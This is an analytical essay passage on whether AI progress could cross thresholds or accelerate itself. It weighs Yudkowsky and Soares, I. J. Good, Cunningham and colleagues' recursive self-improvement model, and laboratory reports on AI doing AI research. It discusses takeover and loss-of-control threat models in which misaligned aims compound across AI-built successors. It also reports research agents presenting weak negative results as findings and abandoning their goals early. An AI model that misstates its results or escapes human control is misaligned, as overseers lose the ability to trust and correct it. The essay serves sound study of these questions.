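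*AI is Not Normal Technology* combines speed and number by asking readers to imagine a million von Neumanns working together at machine speed. They would surely transform mathematics. But in a hospital, they would still have to wait ten years to learn a drug's ten-year effects. They would also need to divide their problems into parts, and a million copies of one mind might all share the same blind spots.

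### Critical thresholds

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, think AI may gain such abilities abruptly. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer "Probably". They argue that AI could improve smoothly and still pass a point where its effects change completely, like a pile of uranium growing past its critical size.

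Yudkowsky and Soares cite the comparison between human and chimpanzee brains as evidence that intelligence has such points. They add that human brains grew gradually, and that people have no special "engineering" module that would explain the moon landings. They argue that if humans can pass such a point, AIs probably can too.

The comparison has the weakness already described, that people also had a growing store of shared knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares partly allow for this by suggesting that the ability to communicate may have been what mattered, and that AI, which learned from human language and science from the start, may not have to cross the same threshold.

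Their own figures also count against a simple version of the argument. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion, about 1,200 times as many. That growth amounts to five or six successive three- or fourfold increases in four years. The models became much more useful, but no single increase produced anything like the gap between a chimpanzee and an engineer.

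A better version involves several abilities that all have to be good enough. As in Kremer's O-ring model, suppose performance depends on five abilities multiplied together. If four are at 90% and long-term memory is at 10%, performance is about 7%. Raising memory to 90% brings performance to 59%, nine times as much. Yudkowsky and Soares mention long-term memory and continuous learning as abilities whose absence may be holding AI back.

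This is possible, but people could predict when a reactor would become critical because they could count neutrons, and nobody has a comparable measurement for general intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't know how far away any threshold is, and that reaching it might take a model a few times larger or a decade of further science. They rightly take this uncertainty as a reason to prepare early, but it gives no reason to expect a threshold soon. They add that their main argument doesn't need thresholds.

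### Closing the loop

They also mention a more precise threshold, the point at which AI systems build better AI systems in a feedback loop. The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for it in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design one better than itself. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

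That doesn't follow. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, the second designs one 5% better than itself, the third 2.5%, and so on forever. Every machine designs a better one, but none is more than about 21% better than the first. Good's argument holds only if the improvements stay the same size, or at least shrink more slowly than this.

Civilisation has long been in this kind of loop. People used machine tools to make better machine tools, and engineers design computers on computers. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) remark that if "recursive self-improvement" meant only that a technology contributes to its own improvement, it would describe almost any technology since the dawn of humanity.

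If an AI system carried out the whole research cycle without people, the supply of researchers would change first. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort, and it takes decades to raise and educate a researcher. A laboratory whose researchers are programs could add more by buying computers. Work on the next advance could also begin before any person had read and understood the last one.

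These are differences in degree, though perhaps enormous ones. Losing the people who can look at a planned machine and decide not to build it is closer to a difference in kind. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) raises the possibility that occasional faults in models' aims would compound as the models built their successors, until people lost control. In von Neumann's terms, the danger is that the machines would copy their abilities accurately but not their purpose. The paper also raises the hopeful possibility that models would be wise enough to stop by themselves.

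In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, propose building AI that is good at doing research with people, from choosing problems to analysing errors, so that both the people and the AI improve. They recommend creating new tests and training data for these skills, as developers have already done for programming. They claim that this "co-improvement" would be faster and safer than having AI improve itself alone.

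The claim about speed is plausible while people and AI are good at different things, but Weston and Foerster support it with examples from the history of AI research rather than an experiment. They also expect AI to surpass people in more and more respects. A researcher who kept intervening would then start to make results worse, by the arithmetic of second opinions, unless she intervened more selectively. The claim about safety is stronger, because a person can steer without being the faster researcher, as long as she can tell a good direction from a bad one.

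Good and the advocates of co-improvement differ more about how to reach superintelligence than about the result. Weston and Foerster expect co-improvement, if it succeeds, to produce a superintelligent system that can improve itself. They also envision a world in which people are always a necessary part of decisions, but once such a system existed, people would be necessary only if rules required their involvement.

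### When progress feeds itself

Cunningham and colleagues give the condition that Good left out. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and computers for training. In their basic model, the condition is that a 1% improvement in AI methods raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1%. At exactly 1%, methods keep improving by the same percentage each year. Below 1% they still improve, but the percentage falls. (A chain reaction with k below 1, by contrast, dies out.)

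The effect has to pass through three links, which multiply:

return to research × research effort gained per point of capability × points gained from better methods > 1.

They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index and the quality of methods by how little computation a model needs to reach a given capability. For the first link, they estimate that methods became three times as efficient each year while research effort also tripled, so the return is 1. For the third link, multiplying efficiency by e, about 2.7, adds about 6.5 points to the index. The second link must therefore be more than 1/6.5, which means each extra point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

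To estimate the loop's current strength, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave no clear benefit at the start, when Becker and colleagues found a slowdown. Anthropic staff later reported getting four times as much done with AI. Over 16 points, a fourfold gain compounds to about 9% a point, so the loop has a little over half the strength it would need.

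In one turn of the loop, tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. Each point makes research 9% more productive, so research becomes nearly 1.9 times as productive overall. But the laboratory needs three times the research effort to triple efficiency again in the same time, and it has to make up the shortfall with more people and more computers, as it does now.

Cunningham and colleagues call this a very rough calculation and think the second link has been getting stronger, which an average can fail to show. If the first eight points made research 1.5 times as productive and the next eight made it 2.7 times as productive, the gain per point rose from about 5% to about 13%, which would put it close to the threshold. But if AI has only doubled the researchers' output, the average is about 4%.

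The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast methods improve, which don't all cover the same parts of the process. The table applies their formula to some of these estimates, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
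| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the current 9% would already be enough, which makes "not yet" a less secure finding than it sounds. This doesn't show that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun, since research effort may also have grown faster than threefold.

The condition does not require people to be absent. A laboratory with a fixed staff could meet it, and a fully automated one could fail to if new ideas became hard enough to find. People could, however, be a bottleneck. If AI speeds up only part of the research, the fixed human part eventually holds back the rest, and the acceleration is what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Shortages of data or of computers for experiments could have the same effect even in a fully automated laboratory.

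The acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become very good at work that a program can check, such as making training run faster, without improving much at the rest of what people want done. Methods would then improve faster and faster while the economy hardly changed.

### Engineering without judgement

The best evidence on how much of the loop AI already performs is what the laboratories report about themselves. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at the company in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was a fourfold gain, and Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower.

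Anthropic also reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks that staff gave it in Claude Code, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged the sessions and counted one as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. The success rate doesn't measure how quickly projects get finished. A laboratory could trust AI with more of its work and still finish its projects no sooner if people couldn't check the work fast enough, and Anthropic says that human review of code is already a bottleneck.

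Anthropic says that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement, meaning its choice of which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. To measure part of this, it took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. But these were moments when the researcher had chosen badly, and in 127 others, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

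Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested judgement over whole projects. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had to answer each question in a paper of its own, with six days, $3,000 for model use and separate credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

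The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and then presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. AI reviewers raised many of the objections the authors later made and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures.

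Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. The original researchers had also spent months on their questions, so it would help to know what good researchers produce in six days. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

Anthropic describes a project that went much better, in which agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers they could close. Two researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computation, though the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, whereas the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' projects had to decide for themselves what would count as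 an answer.

That judgement may be the main thing people still contribute, but it's unclear how much it protects their role in the work. Anthropic argues that AI research advances mostly through small, measurable improvements, with a new paradigm only every few years. If so, AI progress could speed up a great deal even if people kept making all the judgements, at least where a scoring rule can measure that progress.

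### Observations that would count for each side

A laboratory could test for self-sustaining acceleration by keeping its staff, computers and data fixed and timing two equal improvements in a row. If the second took less time than the first, the loop would be strong enough to sustain acceleration, at least for the moment. No laboratory is likely to freeze its inputs for a test, so outsiders have to estimate the links separately. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much laboratories spend on running AI for their own research, and outsiders can't estimate the second link well without that data.

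Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that events are already proving them wrong. It cites a Forecasting Research Institute trend projecting that language models will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027, and a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, adapting its arguments to its opponents, won most debates against people. To refute the forecasting prediction, however, AI would need a clear and lasting lead over trained teams, not just parity. A fair test of persuasion has to measure what people do, such as whether they give money away against their interests, because someone can lose a debate and still act as before.

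According to a commenter in the online discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan also said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That test is useful because it has a date, but people would need to agree beforehand on how many errands the assistant could get wrong and still count as working.

None of these tests addresses what Narayanan and Kapoor call the core of their thesis, that institutions limit how quickly capability turns into power. They say a new breakthrough is no reason to doubt it. Evidence about control should count against it, for example if hospitals, banks and armies let AI systems make decisions that no person could reverse in time, because rivals who kept people in charge were too slow. It would count in their favour if AI became much more capable and such organisations still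 required a person's approval without losing out to competitors.

The threshold argument is harder to test, because not having seen a threshold so far never rules out one further on. But Yudkowsky and Soares name candidates for the missing piece, and developers are trying to supply some of them. If a model gained reliable long-term memory and soon improved sharply on many unrelated tasks, that would support the argument. The comparison with early humans would be much weaker if developers supplied several of the missing pieces and each brought only an ordinary improvement.
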